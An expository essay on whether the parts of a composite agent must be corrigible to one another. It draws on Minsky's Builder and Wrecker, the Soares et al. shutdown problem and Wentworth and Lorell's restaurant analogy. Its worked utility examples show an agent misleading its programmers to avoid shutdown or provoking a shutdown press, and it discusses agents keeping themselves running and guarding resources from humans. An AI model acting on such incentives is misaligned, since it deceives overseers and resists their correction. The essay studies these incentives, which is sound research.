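# Internal conflict in agents made of parts, and whether the parts must be corrigible to one another

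## Agents made of parts, and what it means to be corrigible

Many agents consist of smaller agents. A company has departments, a state has ministries and citizens, and a person has conflicting drives. A *composite agent* is an agent whose behaviour results from the interaction of parts that we can also describe as having goals. A *subagent* is a part that has its own goals and makes its own choices.

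In AI safety research, an agent is *corrigible* if it accepts correction, change or shutdown by another party without resisting, deceiving or working around that party. Researchers first applied the term to machines and the people in charge of them, and some have since extended it to the parts of a single agent. This raises the question of whether a composite agent stays free of internal conflict only if its parts are corrigible to one another. If so, we would expect corrigibility in well-functioning composite agents in general; if not, designers still have to build it in deliberately.

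In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky uses a child playing with blocks to show how parts of a mind can conflict. The child likes to build towers and also likes to knock them down, so Minsky imagines one agent called Builder and another called Wrecker. If there is no tower to knock down, Wrecker first has to get Builder to make one. They conflict when the tower is high enough for Wrecker but Builder would still add to it. The simplest rule would let Wrecker decide, because it started the job, but Minsky thought a real child's mind was more complicated. A higher agent, Play-with-Blocks, may have activated both of them, and it competes with others such as Play-with-Dolls. If the dispute goes on too long, Play-with-Blocks loses control, then the still higher agent Play weakens too, and Eat or Sleep may take over before either Builder or Wrecker gets the tower it wanted.

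### Subagents and subgoals

Minsky had stated the idea earlier in *Plain Talk About Neurodevelopmental Epistemology* (1977), which sketched a theory he was developing with Seymour Papert that the mind is an organised society of communicating agents. Builder came from engineering work. In *Examining the Society of Mind*, Singh quotes Minsky's recollection that a block-stacking robot needed Move, See, Grasp and hundreds of other little programs, because no single method ever worked well by itself.

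Minsky's agents are much simpler than the subagents of recent work. He wanted to explain how a mind could arise from mindless parts, and his glossary defines an agent as any part or process of the mind that by itself is simple enough to understand. A program like Grasp has no way to resist its neighbours, so the question of whether it is corrigible hardly arises.

Later writers set more demanding criteria. In *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), Jan Kulveit looks for systems in which it is useful to model both the whole and its parts as agents. This test borrows from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the practice of predicting something's behavior by attributing beliefs and desires to it. A corporation passes because we can predict much of its behavior by attributing to it a strategy and a view of the market, but a crowd in a shopping mall probably does not. *Notes on Compositional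 Agency* reports a stricter suggestion from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, that a part should count as a subagent only if it has situational awareness, meaning that it responds strategically to its place in the wider world.

The parts can pass such a test while the whole fails it. In a toy model from a commenter on Kulveit's essay, two players each choose heads, tails or the flip of a fair coin. Each wants to match the other and believes that the other will see a fixed choice coming and do the opposite. Flipping the coin is then the best choice for each of them, and an observer can make sense of each player as an agent. But if we treat the pair as one agent that controls both choices, the two coin flips give an even mixture of the four possible results, and a mixture can never be strictly better than the best result in it. No goal about those results makes the double flip the pair's single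 best choice, so on this definition the pair does not act with intent, even though both players do.

An agent can also have several goals without having subagents. A traveller who wants to visit a friend abroad has to renew a passport, buy a ticket and find someone to feed the cat. The visit is a *terminal goal*, one that the traveller pursues for its own sake (or near enough for this example). Buying the ticket is an *instrumental goal*, which the traveller pursues only because it helps with another goal. A *subgoal* is a goal that an agent pursues because it serves another one. Subgoals can collide, for instance if the ticket uses up the money for the passport, but unlike subagents they cannot lie or break promises.

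The standard model of an undivided agent is the *expected-utility maximiser*. It rates every outcome *o* on one numerical scale, *U(o)*, and picks the action *a* with the highest probability-weighted sum, Σ *P(o | a) · U(o)*. For example, an even chance of utility 10 or 0 scores 5, so the agent prefers a certain utility of 6. The scale's unit and zero point are arbitrary, because multiplying every value by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to every value, doesn't change the agent's choices.

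This is harmless with only one agent, but it causes problems when we compare parts. If Builder's values run up to 10 and Wrecker's up to 1,000, it does not follow that smashing matters more. We can avoid this problem by looking for a *Pareto improvement*, a change that makes at least one part better off and none worse off. To recognise one, we need to know only how each part ranks the results. If there are enough blocks, a tower for Builder and another for Wrecker is a Pareto improvement compared with a standoff over one tower.

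### Corrigible toward a principal

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, despite default incentives to resist. This definition is still in use (Nayebi, 2026). The party whose corrections the agent accepts is its *principal*. In this original sense, the principal is outside the agent and has authority over it.

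The default incentives come from the agent's goal and don't depend on a wish to live. Suppose an agent maximises *U* and learns that its programmers meant to give it a different goal, *U\**. A future in which the agent pursues *U\** is usually poor as measured by *U*, so the agent has a reason to prevent them from changing its goal, and perhaps to mislead them about which goal it has. Keeping one's goals intact is *instrumentally convergent*, meaning that it is useful for many different terminal goals, as money is.

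One possible solution is to give the agent two goals and a switch between them. Soares and colleagues analyse a utility function that rewards ordinary work until somebody presses a shutdown button, and rewards shutting down after that. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the work is worth 10, shutting down after a press is worth 4, and the chance of a press is one half. The agent then expects 7. If it can cut the chance of a press to one tenth by using 1 unit of work to mislead its programmers, it expects 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5, so it misleads them. If shutdown is worth 16 instead, the agent has a reason to provoke a press. It expects 13 if it behaves, but 15.3 if it uses 1 unit of work to raise the chance of a press to nine tenths. If shutdown is worth 10, the same as the work, the agent gains nothing by changing the chance of a press, however little work that takes.

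Balancing the two values in this way does not fully solve the problem. Soares and colleagues knew of no design that met all their requirements, including the requirement that any new agents the agent builds must also obey shutdown commands. They also thought it unwise to build a system that would resist if it could and then prevent it from resisting. They compare this to fixing a toaster design that burns the bread by adding a cooling element to compete with the heating coil. So a part that gives way only because it is too weak to resist is not corrigible in their sense.

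Corrigibility includes shutting down on request, not deceiving anyone and keeping safety measures in repair. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) covers only the first of these, considering agents that shut down on request in specified circumstances and do not try to prevent the request. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, including malicious ones. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, sets a similar limit by defining corrigibility in terms of changes that come through designated channels. All of this assumes that someone has settled who the principal is. In practice an AI system may have several, including its developer, operator and user, and the survey treats whose interests come first as partly a question of governance.

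### Corrigible toward other parts

Neither Builder nor Wrecker is the other's principal, so corrigibility between parts at the same level is a newer and looser notion, with no agreed definition. Roughly, a part is corrigible toward the others if it does not obstruct them, stays predictable to them and lets them intervene in what it is doing.

Several features of the older notion of corrigibility still apply between parts. The essay *Corrigibility = Tool-ness?* suggests that being corrigible may be much the same as being a good tool. A tool's users nearly always need to see what it is doing and correct it when it goes wrong. A good tool also respects modularity, doing its own job without disturbing the rest of the system. A part can do all this without having a superior. A Builder of this kind would stack the blocks in plain view, leave them unglued, and stop when Wrecker reached in. It would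 not have to explain how it stacks them. Minsky thought that agencies in the mind mostly use one another without understanding how the others work, which he called "exploitation".

Corrigibility is useful largely because the principal's judgment prevails when the agent and principal disagree. That authority is lost when the parts of an agent must be corrigible to one another. If Builder stops whenever Wrecker objects, and Wrecker stops whenever Builder objects, one objection from each stops them both. They need a further rule about who yields when, which corrigibility does not supply. The parts could instead treat each other's objections as one consideration among many, but this is weaker than what Soares and colleagues had in mind. Showing that the parts of a working agent weigh each other's objections is easier than showing that they defer, but it tells us less about whether the agent would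 let anyone switch it off.

### How parts come into conflict

*Internal conflict* is a state in which the parts of an agent interfere with each other, so that the whole or some part does worse than it could. In the simplest form, the parts waste something they share, such as blocks, money or time, and so miss an available Pareto improvement. The whole may also suffer, as when Play-with-Blocks loses control of the child because its subordinates are in conflict. Minsky generalized this in his principle of noncompromise, which Nygren reproduces in *Glossary of Terms*: the longer a conflict lasts among an agent's subordinates, the weaker that agent becomes among its own competitors.

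A part can also be worse off for belonging to the whole, even when nothing is wasted. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) formalize this in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. Each part *i* has a probability distribution over outcomes, *Pᵢ*, and a measure of its own welfare, *Wᵢ*. Joining the group replaces *Pᵢ* with a common distribution *P*. The part's welfare gap is its expected welfare under *P* minus its expected welfare under *Pᵢ*, and the group is "unanimously compositional" if the gap is zero or more for every part. When the gap is negative for some part, there may be no Pareto improvement left to make. If Wrecker gets every tower as soon as it is three blocks high, nothing is wasted, but any concession to Builder would make Wrecker worse off. Kulveit describes something like this in people who run an "internal dictatorship" that suppresses many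 of their own motives. He prefers arrangements in which the different desires can trust the whole.

Conflict can take the form of lies and broken agreements too. In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo describes an agent's goals as bargaining with one another, and says that outside incentives affect how easily they can make binding agreements. Suppose Wrecker promises to wait for the tenth block but knocks the blocks down at the sixth. Builder then has less reason to start again the next day. Both would gain from a deal they could rely on, but lack of trust keeps them from reaching this Pareto improvement, and having more blocks would not help.

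The parts of a composite agent may not need to be corrigible to one another to avoid conflict. Minsky describes two ways to end a dispute without corrigibility. In cross-exclusion, each agent inhibits all the others, so only one can be active at a time. Alternatively, an independent agency takes control and both disputants lose. But Minsky's agents are too simple to resist. Soares and colleagues point out that it is easy to make a simple system stop at the press of a button, and that the difficulty begins with agents capable of disabling the button. A fair test of whether corrigibility is needed therefore requires parts that could resist if they had reason to.

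Corrigibility between parts may not be enough, since a Builder that gives way so often that it never finishes a tower resists and deceives nobody but is still worse off than it would be alone. It also may not protect outsiders. Builder and Wrecker could make peace by taking a sister's blocks, and their being corrigible to each other would not help her. The effect on outsiders matters most for AI safety, because the corrections that Soares and colleagues cared about come from people outside the machine. The idea that conflict-free parts must be corrigible is most plausible where all of them serve one terminal goal, like chefs in one restaurant, because a chef who spoils a colleague's dish then damages what he is working for.

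## Parts that share a goal: the chefs in one restaurant

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, use the example of a restaurant to argue that a goal which serves another goal has limits that a terminal goal lacks. If they are right, a part that pursues such a goal will take care not to obstruct the other parts, even if nobody has trained it to. This would provide much of what researchers want from corrigibility, at least inside the composite agent.

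### From one cake to a busy kitchen

The argument starts with a baker whose only terminal goal is to make one chocolate cake. If the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done, the baker has lost nothing. The baker has milk, eggs and flour but no cocoa powder, so getting cocoa becomes an instrumental goal. The cocoa would be useless if the baker smashed the eggs and spilled the milk on the way out to get it. The search for cocoa therefore has unstated constraints, such as leaving the eggs whole and the oven working. In general, someone who pursues an instrumental goal has a reason not to make the other subgoals of the same terminal goal much harder.

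These constraints follow from ordinary expected-utility reasoning. Suppose that running to the shop always gets the cocoa but breaks the eggs half the time, while walking keeps the eggs intact and gets the baker there before closing 90% of the time. A baker who wanted only cocoa would run. But the cake needs both cocoa and eggs, so a baker who wants the cake has a 50% chance of success by running and a 90% chance by walking, and will walk even without a separate concern for eggs.

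The constraints last only as long as other subgoals remain. One commenter on the essay suspects that instrumental goals are not safe in themselves, and that the cake example works because a higher goal usually produces several subgoals, none important enough to override the rest. This seems right about the cake, since a baker whose only remaining job is to take it out of the oven has no reason to save any milk.

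Wentworth and Lorell next imagine a chef whose terminal goal is the restaurant's long-term success, so he always plans for more orders. A customer orders a chocolate cake, and baking it becomes an instrumental goal. The chef doesn't know what customers will order tomorrow. Suppose he can finish the cake sooner by ruining a pan, and the time saved is worth 1 to the restaurant. If there is a 30% chance that somebody will order a dish that needs the pan, and that dish is worth 10, ruining the pan means an average loss of 3. He should therefore spare the pan, even though he doesn't know which dish it will be used for. The constraint now covers a range of possible subgoals, each weighted by its probability.

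The chef also has colleagues cooking other dishes for the same restaurant. If he uses some of the eggs and leaves the rest on a windowsill, he wastes no eggs, but the next chef will waste time looking for them. He can avoid this by putting the eggs back where everyone expects them, or by telling the others where they are. So he has a reason to be predictable and, when he can't be, to make what he is doing visible.

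Clean plates, empty counter space and money help with almost any dish, which makes them instrumentally convergent within the restaurant. Instrumental convergence usually worries AI safety researchers, because it gives an agent a reason to seize whatever is useful for many goals. A chef who cared only about one cake would grab the plates early. But a chef who cares about the whole restaurant knows that his colleagues need plates for a goal he shares, so he leaves the plates within their reach and clears a counter himself when he can do it more easily than they can.

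Wentworth and Lorell emphasise that none of this needs "special sauce", and that the result sounds a lot like corrigibility. The chef avoids obstructing the others, who can see what he is doing and predict what he will do. But corrigibility between parts, as described earlier, also means letting the others intervene, and the story of the eggs and plates does not show that the chef would allow this.

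### Whether a chef is like a tool

Intervention plays a larger role in *Corrigibility = Tool-ness?* (2024), an earlier paper by the same authors that compares corrigibility with being a good tool. The comparison begins with how people plan. Someone who decides to decorate a flat with paintings can leave open how to fix them to the wall. Many plans have similar gaps, and a screwdriver is a tool because it fills a whole class of them, those that involve attaching things to each other.

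Leaving gaps in a plan is only useful if we can fill each one later without redoing the rest. A good tool therefore has few side effects across many settings, because its maker can't know what else the user is planning. A screwdriver that sprayed flames out of the back would still turn screws, but it would be a bad tool in a wooden building. *Corrigibility = Tool-ness?* also describes a screwdriver that flicks the lights on and off and posts pictures of the user's hand on Instagram, which is less dangerous but still a nuisance on a building site. The chef who leaves a pan free for an unknown future dish is avoiding side effects for the same reason.

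*Corrigibility = Tool-ness?* treats visibility and correction as requirements of nearly every job that people use tools for, not as part of what makes something a tool. For example, a drill should let its user feel when the resistance suddenly rises, or the user will strip screws and crack the wood.

Unlike a screwdriver, the chef has the restaurant's success as his own terminal goal, so he can disagree with his colleagues about how to achieve it. A tool has no view about what its user should want. According to *Corrigibility = Tool-ness?*, a corrigible system could not take on a task such as working out what the user ought to want and then doing it.

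Suppose a colleague tells a chef to throw away a cake because the cream has gone off. Serving the cake is worth 10 to the restaurant if the cream is good and −50 if it is bad. If he thinks there is a probability *q* that she is right, serving it is worth 10(1 − *q*) − 50*q*, or 10 − 60*q*, and throwing it away is worth 0. He should throw it away if *q* is above one sixth. If he has tasted the cream and puts *q* at 5%, he should serve the cake, and if she is likely to insist, he has a reason to tell her falsely that he has thrown it away.

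An agent that was corrigible to her, in Soares and colleagues' sense, would stop either way. The chef treats her objection as evidence, and gives it more weight the more he trusts her judgment. In most kitchens this may be enough, because chefs who work together usually have some reason to trust each other. But it means a shared goal gives the chefs the strongest reasons to keep the kitchen tidy and work in the open, and a weaker reason, which depends on trust, to accept correction.

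### Eggs at a price

The chefs' constraints are vague about amounts, such as how many eggs the pastry chef should leave for the others. A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's essay offered a version of the idea that answers this. In the commenter's example, a single mind controls many robots and cannot plan all their movements jointly because there are too many combinations. It could give every scarce resource, including iron ore and hours of robot time, a virtual price. It would then go through its decisions one at a time, look for ways to "make money" on each, and adjust the prices as it went.

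Suppose the kitchen has 10 eggs. The pastry chef adds 10√*a* to the restaurant's success by using *a* eggs, and the omelette chef adds 20√*b* by using *b* eggs, so each additional egg a chef uses adds less than the one before. The restaurant's goal is to maximize 10√*a* + 20√*b*, with *a* + *b* no greater than 10.

| Eggs for the pastry chef | Eggs for the omelette chef | Total output |
|---|---|---|
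| 10 | 0 | 31.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 67.1 |
| 2 | 8 | 70.7 |
| 0 | 10 | 63.2 |

At the best split, an egg must be worth the same at the margin to both chefs, since otherwise the restaurant could do better by moving a little egg from one to the other. A little more egg is worth 5/√*a* per egg to the pastry chef and 10/√*b* per egg to the omelette chef. Setting these equal gives *b* = 4*a*, so the pastry chef should have 2 of the 10 eggs and the omelette chef 8. The marginal value of an egg is then 5/√2, or about 3.54, for both chefs.

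Suppose both chefs must pay a price *p* for each egg, and each decides alone how many to buy. The pastry chef maximises 10√*a* − *pa*, so he buys 25/*p*² eggs. By the same reasoning, the omelette chef buys 100/*p*². At a price of 2.5 they ask for 20 eggs in total, which is too many, and at a price of 5 they ask for only 5, which leaves half the box unused. At about 3.54 they ask for 2 and 8, which uses the whole box. Each chef can follow this price instead of an instruction to leave some eggs for the others, without knowing the other's recipe or even that the other exists.

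Another commenter explained why this works. A problem about allocating a resource has a dual, a related problem about what the resource is worth. Here the dual is to find the price that minimises the value of the eggs plus the chefs' combined profits. At a price *p*, the eggs are worth 10*p* and the chefs' best profits are 25/*p* and 100/*p*, so we minimise 10*p* + 125/*p*. The minimum comes at the same price, about 3.54, where the total is 70.7, equal to the largest output the kitchen can achieve.

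Human firms can do this too. The commenter who proposed the internal prices gives the example of a couch that takes up 4 of a warehouse's 4,000 square metres, so the firm assigns 0.1% of the warehouse's upkeep to the couch. He says that firms rarely do this and make much better decisions when they do, but a comment is weak evidence about firms in general.

### Whether priced parts need to be corrigible

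If prices can coordinate the parts, the parts may not need to care about each other at all. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Szentes, 2024) cites a well-known economic theorem about Walrasian equilibrium, where prices make supply equal demand. The theorem says that even self-interested and badly misaligned agents then make production decisions that add up to an efficient allocation of resources. Szentes derives the same result for an economy of AI systems, but as a benchmark that assumes perfect transparency, meaning that humans can precisely understand and predict every system's behaviour.

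The theorem assumes that people pay for what they take, which is why it makes corrigibility look unnecessary. At a price of 3.54, the pastry chef buys 2 eggs, produces about 14.1 and keeps a profit of about 7.1. If he could secretly take the other 8 eggs, he would produce 31.6 and, after paying for the 2 he declared, keep about 24.5. A chef who cared only about his own profit would do this whenever he could get away with it. The problem arises for subagents that make their own choices, but not for a single mind that uses prices internally to calculate, since such a mind has nobody to steal from.

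The commenter who proposed the prices suggested that corrigibility here means respecting a system of virtual property rights. Besides eggs, these could cover allowances for making noise or heat. The parts would also have to help find harms that nobody has priced yet. This requires less than deferring to one's colleagues. The pastry chef could keep buying eggs while the omelette chef objects, as long as he paid for them and honestly reported what he used. The system therefore keeps some of corrigibility, in particular honesty and the refusal to work around the rules, but gives no special weight to a colleague's objection.

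Prices can also fail when there are increasing returns, meaning that later units of a resource add more than earlier ones. Suppose the kitchen has 10 eggs and two chefs, each of whom can make only one soufflé, which needs 6 eggs and is worth 30. Fewer eggs make nothing, so the kitchen can produce only one soufflé. At any price below 5 per egg, both chefs order and the kitchen needs 12 eggs, and at any price above 5, neither orders. At exactly 5, each chef does equally well by cooking or staying idle, so the price doesn't determine who should cook. The dual also no longer matches the original problem, because its lowest value is 50 while the kitchen can produce only 30. Somebody has to assign the eggs, or the chefs have to take turns.

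Prices can also fail when what one part wants depends on what another part has. A commenter on the essay illustrates this with a luxury handbag. A rich buyer wants the bag as long as it is exclusive, and a poorer buyer wants it because the rich buyer has one. Once both have it, the rich buyer gives it up and the poorer buyer follows, which makes the bag exclusive again. The cycle repeats, so the price never settles. In other cases there are several stable outcomes. If two social networks each become more useful as more people join, either could end up with all the users, and prices high enough to drive people off either one would work equally well. Parts of a composite agent could easily face the same problem, for instance if two subagents each prefer whichever data format the other is using.

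Finally, working out a charge for some harms may take more effort than avoiding them. One reply in the discussion suggests being overly cautious by default about damage to one's reputation among people who react in complicated ways, and thinking through exceptions one at a time. In a kitchen, this would mean a rule against serving undercooked chicken instead of a charge for it.

### What the shared goal contributes

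Max Harms, who has developed his own account of corrigibility, objected that the points about predictability and visibility apply only to the other chefs, who "are working towards the same overall ends". He doubts that the argument needs the notion of an instrumental goal, because two agents who know they share the same ends will naturally want to coordinate and will make their actions easy for each other to read.

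The egg example supports him. We could add the chefs' outputs together only because both contributed to the restaurant's success, which gave them a common scale that Builder and Wrecker lacked. The price depends on that scale too. If the restaurant became a cake shop and the pastry chef's eggs were worth 30√*a*, the best split would be about 6.9 eggs for him and 3.1 for the omelette chef, at a price of 5.70. If the chefs had no common goal, it would be hard to say what was wrong with the pastry chef taking all ten eggs. The total of 31.6 looks wasteful for the restaurant, but any other split would reduce the pastry chef's output, so none would be a Pareto improvement for the two chefs.

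Instrumental goals can also come without the friendly constraints. Suppose one chef cooks only to pay his rent, and another cooks only to outshine him. Baking a cake is an instrumental goal for both. Each has a reason to protect his own other subgoals, so neither will burn down the kitchen he works in, but neither has a reason to save the other's eggs.

Still, instrumentality may help in a way that Harms's objection leaves out. A chef who knows what the subgoal of making a cake normally requires can keep the counter clear without thinking about the restaurant's finances each time. The constraints turn a remote goal into rules for the task at hand. These rules help the parts coordinate once they share a goal, but don't give them a reason to share one.

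Sharing a terminal goal is not always enough to prevent conflict either, because parts with the same goal can hold different beliefs. Imagine that both chefs want the restaurant to survive, but one is convinced it must stop serving meat and the other is convinced this would ruin it. If they are both stubborn, each has a reason to hide deliveries from the other for the good of the restaurant. Corrigibility would help here if it led the chefs to accept somebody's decision even when they thought it was wrong.

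### The renovation and the missing owner

Another commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's essay doubted even that subprocesses come under natural pressure to be corrigible. A restaurant sometimes has to close to fit in more seats or upgrade its equipment. When the head chef decides to do this, none of the other chefs can pursue their subgoals of cooking good food and earning a living while the kitchen is shut. More generally, the commenter argued that progress towards a terminal goal can involve setbacks, so we can't predict what an agent will do in the long run by looking only at which nearby steps help.

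Suppose the restaurant earns 10 a week, and closing for four weeks would raise this to 12. The closure costs 40 in lost earnings, which the restaurant would recover 20 weeks after reopening (ignoring the builders' bill). If it expects to stay in business for years, the closure is worthwhile. A strict constraint against making colleagues' subgoals harder would forbid the closure, but a price on doing so would allow it if the head chef could show that it is worth more than the 40 it costs. Wentworth and Lorell would probably accept this, because they said in the discussion of prices that they didn't particularly expect hard constraints to appear and had used them mainly to illustrate the idea.

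The lost wages raise a different problem. The chefs in the original story cared only about the restaurant's success. A chef who needs his pay to stay alive has another terminal goal, and no future success of the restaurant may make up for what he loses during the closure. So the renovation is a good objection to any rule that forbids obstructing the other parts, but as an objection to the shared-goal argument, it depends partly on giving the chefs goals they don't share.

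If every chef had to give way whenever a colleague objected, one unhappy pastry chef could block the renovation and keep the old ovens. The restaurant instead needs its chefs to let the head chef shut down their work, and not to resume it in secret. This is corrigibility toward a superior, which is much closer to the original meaning of the word than anything the chefs owe one another.

Harms noticed that the restaurant has no owner. He thinks an overall process that steers the chefs towards the terminal goal is a natural part of the story, and that Wentworth and Lorell should have said explicitly that they were leaving it out. He agrees that a part which resembles an agent will come under pressure to resemble a corrigible one, but his reason is that the owner, meaning the process that pursues the terminal goal, has to be able to abort and modify its parts and shouldn't have to supervise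 them constantly. A part that kept making money after this had begun to damage the goal the money was meant to serve would be failing in much the same way as an incorrigible machine.

Chefs with a shared goal could do without an owner for some purposes. They can use the price of eggs to decide how to divide them, and everyone can follow a rule about where the eggs go. But when prices don't settle the question, as with the soufflés, or when the chefs disagree about what is good for the restaurant, they need somebody with authority, or at least a decision procedure. The owner then provides a rule for who yields, which corrigibility between equals lacks.

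Another commenter accepted that well-built parts should have some features of corrigibility, such as not subverting the higher level and allowing it to shut them down, but warned against assuming they would have them all. The commenter tentatively gave the example of myopia, or not pursuing aims beyond the task at hand. *Corrigibility = Tool-ness?* treats myopia as intuitively a core part of being a tool. That fits a screwdriver, but a chef is supposed to care about the restaurant's long-term success, which is why he saves pans for tomorrow. Someone replied that corrigibility research was originally about shutdown and not subverting higher-level goals, so a part with only those two features would already have the most important ones. That is fair, but the owner needs those features from the chefs, and the argument about eggs and counters does not show that the chefs would have them.

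### Subgoals instead of subagents

The authors replied to Harms that he had misunderstood the idea by thinking about subagents when it was about subgoals. In their view, the terminal goal is an optimisation problem, and each instrumental goal is a smaller optimisation problem with constraints that specify how to avoid interfering with the rest. The pastry chef's smaller problem is to maximise the amount of cake minus 3.54 for each egg used. The restaurant's problem divides up this way whoever does the baking.

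In the exchange under the essay, Harms said that he thinks of corrigibility as a property of agents and hadn't known what a corrigible goal would be. He then restated the idea using the example of a plan to build paperclip factories. A planner could check every action against the final goal of making paperclips. But when several subgoals run in parallel, it has to check combinations of actions, and five subgoals with ten possible actions each give 100,000 combinations. If the planner can restrict each subgoal to local, reversible changes that rarely affect the others, it has only 50 actions to check. The authors' side agreed that this was the idea.

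Harms was still unsure how often such constraints appear in practice. He expects planners in simple situations to check their actions against the final goal instead. He also thinks constraints are usually either brittle or crippling, because an agent that really obeyed them would be paralysed unless it found a clever way around them. A corrigible agent avoids this by asking its principal when it seems to be leaving the normal range. The restaurant has nobody to ask, and he sees this as a major difference between corrigibility and Wentworth and Lorell's idea.

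The reply about subgoals answers part of the first objection by explaining that the notion of an instrumental goal describes how to divide work so that parts won't conflict if they do their jobs as specified. But it leaves open whether a subagent will do so. The pastry chef's subgoal includes paying for eggs, and a chef who steals them hasn't changed the subgoal but stopped following it. One participant in the discussion of the essay thought that separating instrumental goals from the subagents that pursue them was a big part of its insight, since it lets researchers study corrigibility by studying how problems divide. That may well be a good way to start, but the conflicts that Soares and colleagues worried about begin when an agent has its own reasons to depart from its assigned goal.

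The approach also depends on problems dividing into mostly separate parts. A baker can look for cocoa without thinking about the oven because the two hardly affect each other. Another commenter pointed out that this separation must also be breakable, since otherwise nobody would need to take care to preserve it. Things mostly affect what is near them, so moving equipment around a kitchen changes which jobs interfere with each other. On this view, respecting the other subgoals mostly means keeping track of a few facts, such as the location and condition of the equipment, and leaving them unchanged. Yet another commenter had tried splitting his own goals into smaller and smaller subgoals to see whether they separated naturally. They didn't, and he became more pessimistic, though he admitted that his examples were not much evidence.

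Wentworth and Lorell offer the restaurant as the start of a research programme. They propose to take a class of optimisation problems, break them into subproblems, write out the implicit constraints and look for recurring patterns. The example of the ten eggs is about the smallest case, with a price as the constraint. They also suggest training a system to work alongside many copies of itself or other systems, to see what happens. They most hope to find that roughly the same constraints recur for many different terminal goals, because a part that respected them might get along even with agents that don't share its goal.

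## Parts and outsiders that share no goal

The chefs keep out of each other's way because they all want the restaurant to succeed, but that shared goal gives them no reason to be considerate to anyone outside it. Wentworth and Lorell admit that such a chef might happily make life harder for a taxi driver in another city. In the second half of *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, they try to extend the chef's consideration to the taxi driver, and then to do without the restaurant's goal.

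### From the kitchen to the whole world

Suppose that most goals in the restaurant require only clean plates, counter space and money. A chef who never makes these harder to get will rarely obstruct anybody, whatever each person ultimately wants. Wentworth and Lorell call this being generally corrigible. An agent could in principle do the same for the whole world, by keeping track of what most goals require and leaving it available.

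They then ask whether such an agent needs a different kind of goal at the top, a terminal goal, since a general-purpose mind already has to handle subgoals and subgoals of subgoals. They imagine an AI system whose highest goals have the same built-in constraints as its instrumental ones. It would stay out of the way of people's projects. It would also try to be predictable and make information about its behaviour easy to get, which an agent that only minimised its effects on the world would not do.

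Four claims have to be true for this to work. First, most goals must require the same few things. Second, an agent that leaves those things available must thereby leave most people's projects mostly unharmed. Both claims are empirical and could be true in a kitchen but false on a battlefield. Third, it must be possible to build an agent that respects strangers' needs even when this serves none of its other goals, which is partly an engineering question. Fourth, not interfering with others and being open about it must amount to corrigibility, which depends on what we mean by the word.

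The claim about shared needs describes only a tendency. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports an argument by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that randomly selected desires bias an agent towards particular choices without guaranteeing them. That bias may be enough to make sparing the plates a good general policy, but there will be exceptions.

*The Veto Variable* also identifies a shared need that works against people, which is the agent's need to keep running. Any goal that takes time is less likely to be achieved if somebody switches the agent off first, so people's power to override an agent is an obstacle to nearly every goal. An agent without a terminal goal would still have subgoals that take time. Most human projects also require that people be able to stop a powerful machine, so arguably the agent should protect that ability too. But the two needs conflict, and the argument from shared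 needs doesn't settle which should take priority.

### Batteries, cockroaches and squirrels

Harms predicted that an agent with only instrumental goals would be relatively easy to make and would convert the universe into batteries, computers and robots. Energy, computation and labour help with nearly any goal, so the agent might keep accumulating them. He also expected it to learn to guard its resources from "pesky monkeys" like us. Wentworth and Lorell replied that the constraints would forbid this if it interfered with the subgoals of a wide variety of terminal goals. In their view, the agent might build batteries on a large scale, but it would do so without disrupting other plans and would leave the batteries where others could easily use them.

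If the constraints hold, this answers the worry about hoarding, but it is less reassuring about the conversion. Suppose the agent could turn a meadow into a power plant. The power would help with 95 out of 100 goals, and the other 5 require the meadow. An agent that protects what most goals require would build the plant. Many things that people need, such as breathable air, are useless for most of the goals a machine could have. So the proposal protects people only if human goals make up a large share of the goals that count.

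One commenter suggested, as a quick idea, that an agent could multiply the values of different goals instead of adding them. If one plan scores 10, 10 and 0 on three goals and another scores 5 on each, the sums are 20 and 15 but the products are 0 and 125. Multiplying would save the meadow, because the plant reduces some goals to zero. But it would not protect a goal missing from the list, and with a long enough list almost any action might reduce some goal to zero.

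Another commenter remembered a camping trip where a friend played loud dance music in the middle of the night. The others thought this was harmless because nobody else was around for hundreds of metres, but the commenter worried about the squirrels and pigeons asleep in the trees. The campers could all have agreed to respect everyone's basic needs and still disagreed about the music, because they disagreed about who counted. The commenter concluded that an agent must care about those around it for some reason before shared needs can help them.

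A reply conceded the point, adding that the chef's constraints do little to keep the kitchen liveable for cockroaches. Clean counters help every chef and starve the cockroaches. But the reply also suggested that designers might need much less precision. They could aim at a broad region of goals instead of a single exact one, for example by specifying whose needs count without working out what each of them wants. This seems to be the most defensible version of the idea, and it could still save designers a lot of work. However, an agent that protects a chosen group for no further reason has something very like a terminal goal.

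### Who owns the plate

Even among those who count, needs can conflict. If two strangers want the same plate, the agent can't help one without obstructing the other. Harms raised a similar problem when he asked whether he would get to spend the money in the agent's pocket. He then changed the question to matter and energy, and someone answered that he generally wouldn't get to use them, since the agent would be using them for whatever he had asked it to do. He could presumably turn down the agent's intensity, though. This answer assumes that the agent works for him, which a stranger can't assume.

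Wentworth and Lorell's own answer builds on internal prices. They suggest that many different top-level goals lead to similar ways of dividing the world into "property rights", so an agent can be generally corrigible by respecting the rights that these goals have in common. This would improve on a vague duty not to obstruct people, because strangers with nothing in common can trade if they know only what belongs to whom.

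Having some such rules probably helps with many goals, because nearly every project goes better when people know who may use which oven. It is less clear that different goals call for the same rules. Almost every driver wants everyone to drive on the same side of the road, but either side will do. With property there is often no agreement at all, as when two chefs who share no goal both want all ten eggs. The commenter who explained the theory of prices noted that every Pareto-efficient outcome has some set of prices that supports it, so we can't use efficiency to decide who should own the eggs. Convergent property rights may guide an agent's behaviour once somebody has drawn the boundaries, but there is little reason to expect agents with different goals to draw them in the same place.

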